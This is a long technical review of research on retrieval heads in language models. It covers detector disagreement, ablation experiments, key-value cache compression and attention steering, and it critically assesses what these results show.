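Disagreement is more worrying when two scores are supposed to detect the same thing. Bayram compared two scores on the passphrase test. One is how often a head's attention peaks in the needle as the model starts to answer. The other is the attention from the correct answer's tokens back to the needle when the model is given that answer. Bayram divided the number of heads on both scores' lists by the number on at least one, which gave 22% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47% for OLMo-2-7B. If the lists are equally long, about 36% of the heads on each list are also on the other for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 64% for OLMo-2-7B.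 Another run on Qwen2.5-7B gave only 14%, or about a quarter of each list.

Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with activation patching. They ran the model on a text with the needle removed or scrambled, inserted the activity of one head from a run with the needle intact, and measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer. The top ten heads by activation patching and the top ten by LOCOS shared 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B.

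The table puts these results on the same scale. The last column shows the overlap expected between two random lists, which is the list length divided by the number of heads in the model.

| What the researchers compared | Model | Share of each list also on the other | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCOS and activation patching (Gema and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 20% | about 1% |
| LOCOS and activation patching | Gemma-3-12B | 30% | about 1% |
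| Retrieval and contextual heads (Zhu and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25% | about 3% |
| Peak attention and attention from the answer (Bayram) | Qwen2.5-7B | about 36% | about 8% |
| Peak attention and attention from the answer | OLMo-2-7B | about 64% | about 8% |

All of these overlaps are well above chance, so the scores measure something real. But in four of the five comparisons, most heads on one list are missing from the other.

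Some of this disagreement has innocent explanations. Patching one head at a time can miss a head if others do the same job, and LOCOS can miss a head that works through later layers. Gema and colleagues accordingly claim only that their top heads matter as a group. A strict cutoff also exaggerates disagreement, because a tiny difference in score can move a head off the list.

The choice of detector can still change the result of a later experiment. In Mistral-7B, Bayram partly disabled half of the detected retrieval heads and, as a control, did the same to supposedly unrelated heads. When heads were chosen by peak attention, the control also did serious damage, and the model found the needle only 58.5% of the time. When they were chosen by attention from the answer, the control did no damage. The cruder detector had probably missed some retrieval heads, which then ended up in the control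 group. This was one run by one researcher, but the problem could affect any experiment that compares "retrieval heads" with "other heads". Bayram's main conclusions about how retrieval heads encode position held with both detectors, and checking whether conclusions hold in this way is probably more useful than arguing about which list of heads is correct.

### Text and images

Another way to test whether a model has one set of retrieval heads is to keep the detector fixed and change the material. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, did this with six vision-language models, which process image tokens together with text. A photograph contains no words to copy, so they could not score heads by literal copying. Instead, they measured the attention from the question's tokens to the needle and subtracted the attention to the needle when "N/A" replaced the question.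 This removes attention that the needle would attract whatever the question was. They then kept the highest-scoring 5% of heads.

In their text task, the needle is a sentence such as "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse". In the image task, it is a small picture inside a larger one, and the model has to say which of several candidate pictures it saw. The lists of heads for text and images overlapped by 51% on average, ranging from 18% to 64% across models and input lengths. Li and colleagues also showed the models pictures of the text needles, and the heads for these overlapped by 79% with the heads for ordinary text. The needle's content therefore seems to matter more than whether the model receives it as an image.

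Chance differences between samples cannot explain much of the gap between text and images. When Li and colleagues repeated the detection with different examples of the same task, the two lists of heads for Qwen3-VL-8B overlapped by about 95% for text and 85% for images. For Gemma3-12B, the overlap was 92% for text and 97% for images. The overlap between text and images was 51%.

Even for one kind of needle, the list of heads changes with the rest of the input. When Li and colleagues lengthened the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, 71% of the text heads and 60% of the image heads stayed on the list. Changing a haystack from all text to 40% images also replaced some heads, especially for image needles. However, removal experiments showed that the heads found at one length were also important at others, so a head that drops off the list may still matter.

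### From a list of heads to a claim about a behaviour

A high score shows that a head behaved in a certain way on certain inputs, but not that the model needed the head. The claim that the model needed the head is the weakest of the four that an argument from the needle test to another behaviour can involve. LOCOS measures a head's contribution to the answer's logit, but even it can't show that the answer would have changed without that contribution, because other heads may have contributed enough to produce the same answer.

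Disagreement between detectors also affects how to interpret an overlap between two behaviours. Suppose 40% of the heads for needle tests also appear on the list for questions about reports. If different detectors produced the two lists, this is weak evidence that the tasks use different heads, because two detectors may overlap no more than that even on a single task. If one detector produced both lists, and repeating either task with new examples gives 90% agreement, the 40% overlap suggests that the tasks use partly different heads.

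A high overlap between two tasks' lists of heads is hard to interpret when the score is based on attention to the relevant passage. Any two tasks that require the model to look up a passage could produce similar or even identical lists, even if one task then requires copying a word from the passage and the other requires comparing the passage with three others.

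## Disabling retrieval heads and measuring other tasks

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model needs its retrieval heads by masking them during needle tests, questions about news articles and reasoning problems. Later experiments follow much the same design.

### Needles and news articles

Wu and colleagues masked heads in order of retrieval score, starting with the highest, and masked the same number of random heads as a control. According to the 2024 version of the paper, they tested with different needles from the three used to find the heads, so the results don't depend on the wording of those three sentences. In the long-input version of Llama-2-7B, needle accuracy was 63.6% with the top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. Masking about 50 retrieval heads, or 5% of the total, lowered the scores of all three tested models below 50.

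The errors changed as more heads were masked. At first the model left out part of the needle, recommending Dolores Park without the sandwich. With more masked, it made up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. This pattern is expected if each head copies some of the needle's words, so the errors are better evidence of what the heads do than the lower score alone.

For the news questions, Wu and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. GPT-4 wrote questions and answers from paragraphs of recent articles, which Mistral was unlikely to have seen in training. The intact model scored 55.7 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. It scored 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and 56.7 with 50 random heads masked. With 100 heads masked, the scores were 32.3 for retrieval heads and 55.4 for random heads.

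Wu and colleagues report "reductions of 9.2% and 23.1%". These figures match the gaps between masking retrieval heads and masking random heads, for 50 and 100 heads, and they are F1 points rather than percentages. Compared with the intact model, masking retrieval heads lowers the score by 8.2 and 23.4 points. The heads clearly matter for these questions, though the model kept 58% of its score with 100 of them masked. The task also closely resembles the needle test, since a single paragraph states the answer to each question.

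### Written reasoning and direct answers

The reasoning experiments used GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MuSiQue (questions that require facts from several paragraphs). The model either answered directly or first wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. The table gives Wu and colleagues' results as accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU and as F1 for MuSiQue.

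| Benchmark and format | Intact | 50 retrieval heads masked | 50 random heads masked | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, chain of thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MuSiQue, chain of thought | 11.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
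| MMLU, direct answer | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue, direct answer | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 12.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on retrieval heads, while direct answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers. The answer format could make this difference because a model answering an MMLU question directly only has to produce a letter, while a model reasoning in writing has to copy names and numbers from the question, and later from its own earlier steps. Small drops in copying accuracy then add up. If a solution requires eight correct copies and each succeeds 99% of the time, all eight succeed 92% of the time. If masking lowers the rate for each copy to 90%, all eight succeed only 43% of the time. So it makes little sense to ask whether MMLU depends on retrieval heads without specifying whether the model answers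 directly or reasons in writing first.

But the contrast is weaker in the scores than in the summary. The intact model scores only 2.5% on GSM8K when it answers directly, so masking could hardly lower the score. MuSiQue scores change little in either format. Only MMLU shows the contrast clearly. Masking 50 retrieval heads doesn't lower the MMLU score for direct answers, but it lowers the score for written reasoning almost to the level of guessing.

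Masking random heads also hurts written reasoning. On GSM8K, the model lost 23.8 points with 100 random heads masked, more than half of the 43.1 points it lost with 100 retrieval heads masked. Any damage is more likely to cause a mistake in a long answer, whether or not it affects copying.

One of the failures that Wu and colleagues print seems to combine copying errors with an arithmetic error. In the problem, Mishka buys three pairs each of shorts at $16.50, pants at $22.50 and shoes at $42. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model prices the pants at $22 and leaves out the shoes, which look like failures to copy. But it also copies the price of the shorts correctly and then multiplies it incorrectly, getting $59.10 for three pairs instead of $49.50.

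### Removing the heads that LOCOS finds

Gema and colleagues ran a similar experiment on six newer models. They chose heads by LOCOS, which scores how much a head's output from the needle contributes towards the answer, and tested the models on 800 NoLiMa questions that they had not used to score the heads. They graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer in the same order.

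Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 when intact. Removing the top 5 LOCOS heads lowered its score to 0.321, and removing the top 50, about 4% of its heads, lowered it to 0.000. Removing the 50 heads that rank highest on Wu and colleagues' literal needle test lowered it to 0.292, and removing random heads never lowered it below 0.358. Removing LOCOS heads also severely damaged performance in the other five models.

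Qwen3-8B thus keeps nearly three quarters of its NoLiMa score without the heads that a literal test would identify as most important. Removing LOCOS heads, however, also lowered scores on literal needles in five of the six models, although more slowly, so these heads are not a separate system for non-literal retrieval. Gema and colleagues think some of these heads serve both kinds of retrieval and others serve only the non-literal kind.

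They then removed the top 50 heads and tested the models on MuSiQue and BABILong, two benchmarks that had not been used to choose those heads. In BABILong, a long text contains a hidden story about people moving objects around. For example, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, picks it up again and walks to the kitchen, and the model has to say where the football is. The text also names several other rooms, so the model has to follow the story to choose the right one.

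In Qwen3-8B, removing LOCOS heads lowered MuSiQue accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 and BABILong accuracy from 0.62 to 0.20. Barez and colleagues' proposed formula for necessity gives scores of 0.85 and 0.68 for these drops. Removing random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so losing 50 heads does not by itself explain these results.

The results were less consistent in the other models. Removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in only 6 of the 12 combinations. In both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, removing the literal-copy heads harmed MuSiQue performance more than removing LOCOS heads did. On BABILong, however, removing LOCOS heads lowered accuracy in every model, while removing literal-copy heads slightly raised it in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

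Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B appear in both groups. In each model, the same 50 literal-copy heads matter a good deal for one long-document benchmark and apparently not at all for another. Someone who had tested only MuSiQue could easily have concluded that reasoning over long documents generally depends on literal copying. Even where the heads are necessary, they may only retrieve the facts that other components combine.

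### Controls for specificity and circularity

To test whether LOCOS had simply found heads that matter for everything, Gema and colleagues also gave the models questions that need no long text. Some asked which country a city belongs to, some came from a set of questions about popular subjects, such as who the mother of Jesus was, and some were sums such as 47 + 23. They combined the results into a dissociation score:

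dissociation = (R₀ − R) / R₀ − (P₀ − P) / P₀

R₀ and R are the NoLiMa scores before and after removing the heads, and P₀ and P are the average accuracies on the control questions. If NoLiMa falls from 0.401 to zero while accuracy on the controls falls from, say, 0.80 to 0.76, the score is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The score is zero if removing the heads lowers both by the same proportion or lowers neither. LOCOS had the highest peak score of the compared methods in every model, and accuracy on the controls stayed close to its original level.

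This is good evidence that the models still work in some general sense, but weaker evidence that the heads are specific to retrieval, because the control questions are also much shorter and easier than NoLiMa. A slightly impaired model might still answer that Paris is in France but fail to find a fact in a text of 3,000 tokens. Gema and colleagues could have separated these explanations by putting the same sums after 3,000 tokens of irrelevant text. To add 47 and 23, a model has to read both numbers from its input, so it can evidently still use information from a short prompt without these heads.

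Another objection is that the experiment is circular. LOCOS chooses heads because they raise the logit of the right answer, so removing them should lower that logit almost by definition. In reply, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they say also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but from outside the needle. NoLiMa scores stayed near their original level, and they conclude that it matters where the contribution comes from.

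This reply is only partly convincing. By the LOCOS formula, a head also gets a negative score if what it writes from the needle lowers the logit of the right answer. Removing such a head should, if anything, help the model, so the stable scores are not surprising. The control questions are probably a better reply. If LOCOS had found heads that help to write any correct answer, whatever its source, disabling them should have stopped the models from answering "France" as well as "Yuki". MuSiQue and BABILong are also useful evidence, since Gema and colleagues did not use them to choose the heads.

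### Heads that change from one token to the next

All of these experiments remove a fixed list of heads. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead recorded which heads copied from the needle each time the model produced a token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads did so per token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. Of the heads that copied from the needle for either of two consecutive tokens, only 28% did so for both.

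Lin and colleagues argue that even a long fixed list of heads misses most of the active ones, so the active heads are not just rotating within a slightly larger fixed group. They compared the active heads with those that have the highest average retrieval scores, again dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was 0.35 for the top 20 heads and fell to 0.12 for the top 100.

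However, the overlap has to fall when one list is much longer than the other. If 13 heads are active and all 13 are in the top 100, the overlap is 13/100, or 0.13. The observed 0.12 is close to that maximum, so nearly all the active heads were in the top 100. In the other four models, the overlap is 89% to 99% of the maximum. This suggests that each model has a fairly stable group of about a hundred heads and uses a few of them at a time, occasionally along with others.

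This matters for ablation because masking the top 20 heads leaves most of that group unmasked. Lin and colleagues tested the active heads directly by running every step twice. They first ran the model normally and noted which heads were copying, then masked those heads and had the model produce the token again. The needle was "The magic word is", followed by a long random string. Masking the active heads made Llama-3.1-8B fail at almost every text length and needle position. Masking an equal number of the top heads on the fixed list did much less damage.

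The comparison somewhat favours the active heads. They change at every step, so over a whole answer the procedure disables many more different heads than a fixed list does. The scoring is also strict, because one wrong character in the string counts as complete failure. The result still shows that ablating a short fixed list of heads can underestimate how much a model relies on copying. Lin and colleagues found the same order of damage on HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several passages. There they measured each head's attention to the relevant passages, because the answer need not be a copy.

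The difference was smaller in a practical application. Lin and colleagues used the attention of five heads to select which parts of a text the model could see while answering HotpotQA questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the heads afresh at each step gave 45.6% exact answers, compared with 39.8% for a fixed list. The gap was less than one percentage point in two other models, and the fixed list did better in Llama-3.2-3B, with 42.8% against 38.4%.

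### Other heads taking over

The same researchers also observed self-repair as it happened. They masked only some of the heads that were copying at each step and checked whether any new heads began to copy. When they masked five or more, on average between 4.5 and 7 of the 20 highest-ranked heads on the fixed list began copying at the step with the largest response. Even so, masking 20 heads reduced accuracy on the needle test from 100% to zero and often left no head copying in the later steps of an answer.

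Lin and colleagues take this result as proof that the active heads are irreplaceable. The result also shows that a head's effect depends on which other heads are still working.

Self-repair might also explain why some models keep their BABILong accuracy after their literal-copy heads are removed. In Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, though, self-repair would have to work on BABILong but fail on MuSiQue. This is possible, since the tasks differ, but it is not the simplest explanation.

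### Transition heads and general damage

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, looked for heads that retrieve information in one language while the model writes in another. They put an English needle in an English text and had the model answer in another language, such as German. One needle recommends a walk in a park in Beijing, and a head scores if it attends most to "walk" while the model writes "Spaziergang". Patel and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads for German were also among the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads for German.

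They then masked 25 heads of each type while the model worked in a single language, so no task required translation. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three to five languages. MGSM is a multilingual version of GSM8K, and MMLU-ProX consists of multiple-choice questions that require reasoning. MLQA and XQuAD consist of questions whose answers are stated in a passage.

| Benchmark | Intact | Random heads masked | Retrieval heads masked | Transition heads masked |
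|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| MMLU-ProX | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| MLQA | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| XQuAD | 31.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 24.7 |

Masking transition heads lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 3.6% even on English arithmetic problems. Patel and colleagues suggest that multilingual models reason in an internal space that belongs to no particular language, and that these heads help turn the result into words, even when the answer is in English.

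Another possibility is that the heads matter for writing coherent text of any kind. Patel and colleagues took questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly when intact but wrongly under both types of masking, and had another language model classify the errors, including as incoherent if, for example, the model repeated itself or wrote nonsense. On MMLU-ProX in German, 13% of the failures were incoherent with retrieval heads masked, compared with 64% with transition heads masked. In English the figures were 10% and 31%. The classification is reasonably reliable, since a human annotator agreed with it in 39 of 50 cases.

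A model that lapses into nonsense will fail at anything that requires a long answer, so a large drop in reasoning scores doesn't necessarily mean that the disabled heads do any reasoning. The same doubt applies to ordinary retrieval heads when researchers mask many of them. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the model has to write about the "Duskveil Desert" after receiving text describing its sands as glowing in the dark. With 100 retrieval heads masked, it writes a barely intelligible sentence about gnomes in a forest, whereas with 100 random heads masked, it correctly mentions glowing sands and rare minerals.

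Masking random heads is an imperfect control for general damage. Many heads contribute little to any given task, so a random set is likely to contain fewer important heads than a set chosen for its high scores on some test. A better control would mask heads that are equally important for something other than retrieval. Masking random heads can also do substantial harm, as in Patel and colleagues' experiment, where masking 25 of them lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Swahili arithmetic from 48.0% to 27.2%.

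### What takes the place of a head's output

The size of the damage also depends on what researchers substitute for the head's output. Suppose a head writes 6 in some direction of the residual stream when it has found the needle and 4 when it has not, and later layers have adapted to values around 5. Replacing the output with zero removes the information about the needle, but it also shifts the stream by 4 to 6 units, two to three times the 2-unit difference that carried the information. Replacing the output with the average, 5, also removes the information but shifts the stream by only 1 unit.

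Gema and colleagues disable a head by fixing its query, the vector used to score how relevant each position in the text is to the current one. They call this mean ablation, though they do not average the head's output. The head still attends to the text and produces an output, but it can no longer adapt its search to the question. One of their appendices describes an average query calculated from 50 NoLiMa prompts, and another describes setting the queries to zero. With a query of zero, every position gets the same score, so the head spreads its attention evenly.

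Patel and colleagues instead set all of a masked head's raw attention scores to minus one billion, and expect its attention to approach zero everywhere. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if all n positions have the same score, each gets a weight of 1/n, however negative that score is. If their code follows this description, a masked head still outputs an average of what it reads from the whole text.

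Masking can thus mean different things in different papers, so the sizes of the drops may not be comparable. Repeating an ablation with both zeros and averages would help identify general damage. If replacing the retrieval heads' outputs with zeros ruins written reasoning but replacing them with their averages does not, the model probably did not need what those heads retrieved.

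## Keeping or strengthening only the retrieval heads

Engineers use retrieval heads to process long inputs with fewer computing resources and to help models find the right part of those inputs. They usually choose the heads on one task and then run the model on many others, so each application also tests whether the heads matter beyond the task used to choose them.

### Full memory for some heads only

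For each token, a head computes two vectors, a key and a value. The key affects how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is what the head passes on to them when they do. The model stores both in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the input. For Llama-3-8B, a million tokens take up at least 137 GB, more than an 80 GB graphics processor can hold.

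Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, save memory by keeping the full cache for retrieval heads only. The other heads, which they call streaming heads, keep only the first few tokens, which serve as attention sinks, and the most recent ones. To find the retrieval heads, they hid ten random 32-word passkeys in a long text and asked the model to repeat them. They replaced each head's output with a mixture:

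output = α × (output with full attention) + (1 − α) × (output with only the first and recent tokens)

Training changed only the α values. It kept the model's final vectors for the passkeys close to the originals, while a penalty pushed every α towards zero. Heads that kept a high α counted as retrieval heads. Unlike the original retrieval score, this method accounts for what a head writes, but the task is still literal copying.

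If a model can still do some other task with the reduced cache, its streaming heads did not need direct access to distant text. This is close to a test of whether the retrieval heads are sufficient for the task, but the streaming heads are still running. Suppose the model has to say which of two companies is older, and both founding dates are 50,000 tokens back. The retrieval heads could retrieve the dates and the streaming heads could help to compare them. The model would pass even if the retrieval heads did none of the comparing.

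Xiao and colleagues also treated a large share of heads as retrieval heads, keeping the full cache for 25% of the heads in Llama-2-7B and 50% in Llama-3-8B. Only about 3% to 6% of heads passed Wu and colleagues' threshold. Part of the difference is that several heads share each cache in Llama-3-8B, so keeping it for one head keeps it for the others that share it.

With these settings, both models still found needles throughout the text, and Llama-3-8B did so in texts of up to about a million tokens. On LongBench, a collection of 21 long-document tasks, Xiao and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B's average rose from 40.08 to 40.21. Llama-2-7B, with its smaller share of retrieval heads, fell from 37.52 to 34.49. It lost about 9 points on summarising dialogues and 8 on one set of questions about single documents, but gained 2 on HotpotQA.

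### Tasks that hardly need distant text

An unchanged score means little if the task did not require distant text. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues also report results when every head keeps only the first and most recent tokens. The total memory is the same, so each head can read roughly half of the input. The table gives some of the scores for Llama-3-8B.

| LongBench task | Full cache for every head | First and recent tokens for every head | Full cache for retrieval heads only |
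|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval (English) | 81.0 | 49.0 | 87.0 |
| MultiFieldQA (English, one document) | 52.6 | 28.1 | 51.4 |
| MuSiQue (several documents) | 24.2 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 40.4 | 39.3 | 41.6 |
| 2WikiMQA (several documents) | 28.8 | 29.2 | 29.1 |
| TriviaQA | 87.7 | 86.1 | 87.1 |

The passage retrieval and MultiFieldQA scores are good evidence of transfer from passkeys, because they collapse when no head can attend to the older text and recover when the retrieval heads can. HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and TriviaQA provide almost no evidence about retrieval heads, because the model does about as well when half of the text is missing for every head. It may be answering from what it learned in training. The evidence is therefore weakest for questions that combine several documents, which a defender of the needle test would most want to cover.

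The result is clearer on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Llama-3-70B solved 47.9% of the problems with its full cache, 5.6% with every head limited, and 47.1% with half the cache reserved for retrieval heads. Heads chosen for repeating random words evidently also matter for writing short programs, perhaps because a program has to reuse names and details from the instructions.

### Choosing heads with a question that needs reasoning

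*Not All Heads Matter* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) divides the cache more gradually. Each head gets a small basic allowance, plus a share of a common pool in proportion to its importance score. The head then keeps the tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most. Even a low-scoring head can keep some distant tokens, so this is a weaker test of sufficiency than Xiao and colleagues' method.

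They first scored heads with Wu and colleagues' needle test but found it unsuitable because it gives credit only for copying and could not rank the nearly 70% of heads that scored zero. They therefore wrote needles that require a reasoning step. In one, the model has to work out whether John or Mary is younger and then give that person's favourite thing. They also gave heads credit for all their attention to the correct answer, even when their strongest attention was elsewhere.

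They tested the result on six sets of LongBench questions, storing an average of 128 tokens per head, about 1.5% of the text. The fourth column below shows results for the new score with the original needles, which separates the effects of the two changes.

| Model | Full cache | Original score and needles | New score, original needles | New score and reasoning needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32.90 | 30.38 | 31.04 | 32.00 |
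| Mistral-7B | 32.98 | 31.01 | 31.02 | 31.41 |

In Llama-3-8B, the reasoning needles account for 0.96 of the 1.62 points gained. The gain in Mistral-7B is only 0.40 points, which may mean little because Fu and colleagues tried eight sizes for the common pool and report the best result. The original needles already recover most of the full score in both models.

Fu and colleagues call the heads they select retrieval-reasoning heads, but their method scores a head only for attending to the correct answer, such as John's favourite thing, and not for attending to the two ages and comparing them. The method therefore seems to find heads that retrieve the right passage after some other component has done the reasoning.

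### Where retrieval heads are not enough

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the distant text they need includes their own earlier steps. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, ran Xiao and colleagues' method on three such models and on ordinary versions that answer more briefly. The ordinary versions' scores stayed fairly stable as the cache shrank, but the reasoning models' scores did not. The two Llama versions scored almost the same on MBPP with a full cache, so a difference in coding ability is unlikely to explain this.

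In the Llama reasoning model, cutting the cache by 40% lowered scores by about 2 points on both GSM8K and MBPP, and by 16.7 points on AIME24. AIME24 has only 30 competition problems, so that drop means the model solved 6 instead of 11. With a 60% cut, the model lost 11.4 points on GSM8K and 22.2 on MBPP, and solved only 2 of the AIME24 problems.

Du and colleagues then trained the same kind of α values with a different goal. They had the model write full solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems it could already solve, and rewarded α values that led to correct final answers. With heads chosen this way, a 60% cut lowered the MBPP score by 10.8 points, about half as much as before. It still lowered the GSM8K score by 9.7 points, so the new selection barely helped there.

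They also let the highest-ranked heads of each type attend only to the first and recent tokens. In two of the three models, restricting the heads found with mathematics problems damaged reasoning much more than restricting those found with passkeys. In the third, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, the damage was about equal. With the passkey heads restricted, models mostly wrote fluently until they ran out of space, whereas restricting the mathematics heads made them repeat themselves or give wrong answers.

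Du and colleagues conclude that the heads from the mathematics problems are the main drivers of reasoning. But repetition may be a sign of more general damage, as it may have been when Patel and colleagues masked transition heads. The mathematics heads may also do a good deal of retrieval. On questions with 64,000-token inputs, the Llama model scored 49.3 with its full cache. With the cache cut by 60%, it scored 45.3 using the mathematics heads and 35.3 using the passkey heads, even though no training solution had exceeded 8,000 tokens. Passkeys are apparently not the best way to choose heads, even for long inputs.

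### Heads that attend from the question to the evidence

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, replace needles with realistic questions and score a head by how much it attends to the evidence:

query-focused score = (1 / |q|) × (sum of aᵢⱼ over all i in the question and all j in the relevant passages)

where |q| is the number of tokens in the question. Zhu and colleagues' contextual score is similar, but it measures attention from the answer, so the model has to write one first.

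Zhang and colleagues scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 70 examples from LongMemEval, which asks questions about long chat histories. Only 8 of their top 32 heads, the query-focused heads, were also in the top 32 by the original score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the original ones did much less harm. This shows that heads chosen on a realistic task matter for the needle test, but a defence of the test needs to show that heads chosen with needles are the ones that matter for realistic tasks.

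Zhang and colleagues also used the heads to select evidence. After the model reads the whole input once, they rank the passages by how much attention 16 query-focused heads (32 in the largest model) give each one. The model then answers from the top passages alone. For Llama-3.1-8B on LongMemEval, the top ten passages included 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3% when they used the attention of all heads and 77.6% for Stella, a separate retrieval model. They report that this improved the model's answers by over 10%, compared with reading everything at once, both on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, where the model judges whether claims about a book are true. They used LongMemEval to choose the heads for CLIPPER, so heads chosen on chats also worked on books.

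The CLIPPER results also show how much of a task can remain after retrieval has succeeded.

| Model | Share of relevant passages in the top five | CLIPPER score with those five passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2 | 74.1 |

All three models find nearly all the evidence, but the largest scores three times as high as the smallest. The 3B model scores no higher with the selected passages than with the whole book, on which it scores 25.2. On LongMemEval, the same model scores 28.1 with the full history and 48.6 with ten selected passages. Finding the evidence is therefore a large part of its difficulty with chat histories, but not with claims about books. For those, it presumably cannot work out what the evidence implies.

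Zhang and colleagues then used the heads to reorder search results on BEIR, a collection of search tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and news. With Llama-3.1-8B, the query-focused heads averaged 49.7, compared with 48.5 for all heads and 46.3 for RankGPT, which prompts the model to write out a ranking. With the 70B model, RankGPT scored 51.9 and the query-focused heads 50.1. When a model judges relevance well enough, its written ranking can contain more information than the attention of these heads. Zhang and colleagues found that both the new score and the realistic examples contributed to their results.

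### Raising attention while the model writes

*DySCO* uses query-focused heads to change what the rest of the model attends to. Before each new token, it checks which earlier tokens these heads attend to and selects the most important ones. It then adds log β, with β above 1, to the raw attention scores of the selected tokens in every head. This multiplies their weight by β before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If a head gives the right passage 2% of its attention and β is 3, the new share is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.98), or about 5.8%.

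The researchers selected the heads using Natural Questions, a set of ordinary search questions, and used them unchanged on every other task. For Qwen3-8B, the method improved scores on two difficult long-document benchmarks, MRCR and LongBench v2, by up to 25% in relative terms. The method was partly motivated by a simpler test in which the model follows a path through a long list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5%, but gave it much less attention than in shorter lists.

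*DySCO* interprets this as a signal that survives but becomes diluted. That is plausible, but the top 5% of 1,000 connections is still 50, so the heads may not have singled out the right one. Either way, the model failed even though the heads pointed roughly to the right place. The gains also do not show which heads were responsible, because the method raises attention in all of them.

### Pointing to an image and passing it on

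*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same gap with images. In its controlled test, a model sees several photographs mixed with unrelated text and is asked, for example, which caption describes the image containing a zebra. The wrong captions describe other photographs of zebras, so the word alone does not reveal the answer. A pointer head is one that usually gives the right photograph more attention than any other when the model reads "zebra" in the question.

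Visual Haystacks is a more naturalistic benchmark, with questions like "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" Given ten images, the best pointer head in each of four models picked the right one 78.7% to 83.6% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. CLIP, a widely used model for matching images to text, scored 57.3%. This is strong transfer from the controlled test, but only for finding the right image. The model still has to check that image for a bottle.

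Park and colleagues also looked for writer heads by training a small program for each head to identify the right image from that head's output alone. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointer heads were also among the top 100 writer heads, though that is far more than the roughly 9 expected by chance. The researchers then zeroed the outputs of different groups of heads while the model read the question. Zeroing heads that were both pointers and writers lowered accuracy most consistently. Zeroing pointer-only heads had a weaker and less regular effect, and zeroing writer-only heads mattered little more than zeroing random ones. A pointer head's attention can therefore be an excellent way for an engineer to find the right image, even if the model makes little use of the head's output.

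## Following and altering copying heads during training

Ablation shows which components a finished model relies on for a behaviour, but not how that reliance developed. To study this, researchers can save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and see whether a type of head and a behaviour appear together. This is not enough to show a connection, since two things can develop at the same time without one depending on the other, as children's feet and vocabularies do. If researchers then change the training and both the heads and the behaviour shift, that is better evidence.

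### A sudden improvement early in training

Olsson and colleagues relied heavily on this kind of evidence when they proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning with a simple score:

in-context learning score = (loss at the 500th token) − (loss at the 50th token), averaged over many texts

The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. If the average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, which means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

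In models of every size with more than one layer, this score improved sharply during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models had no such period. This fits the proposal, because an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

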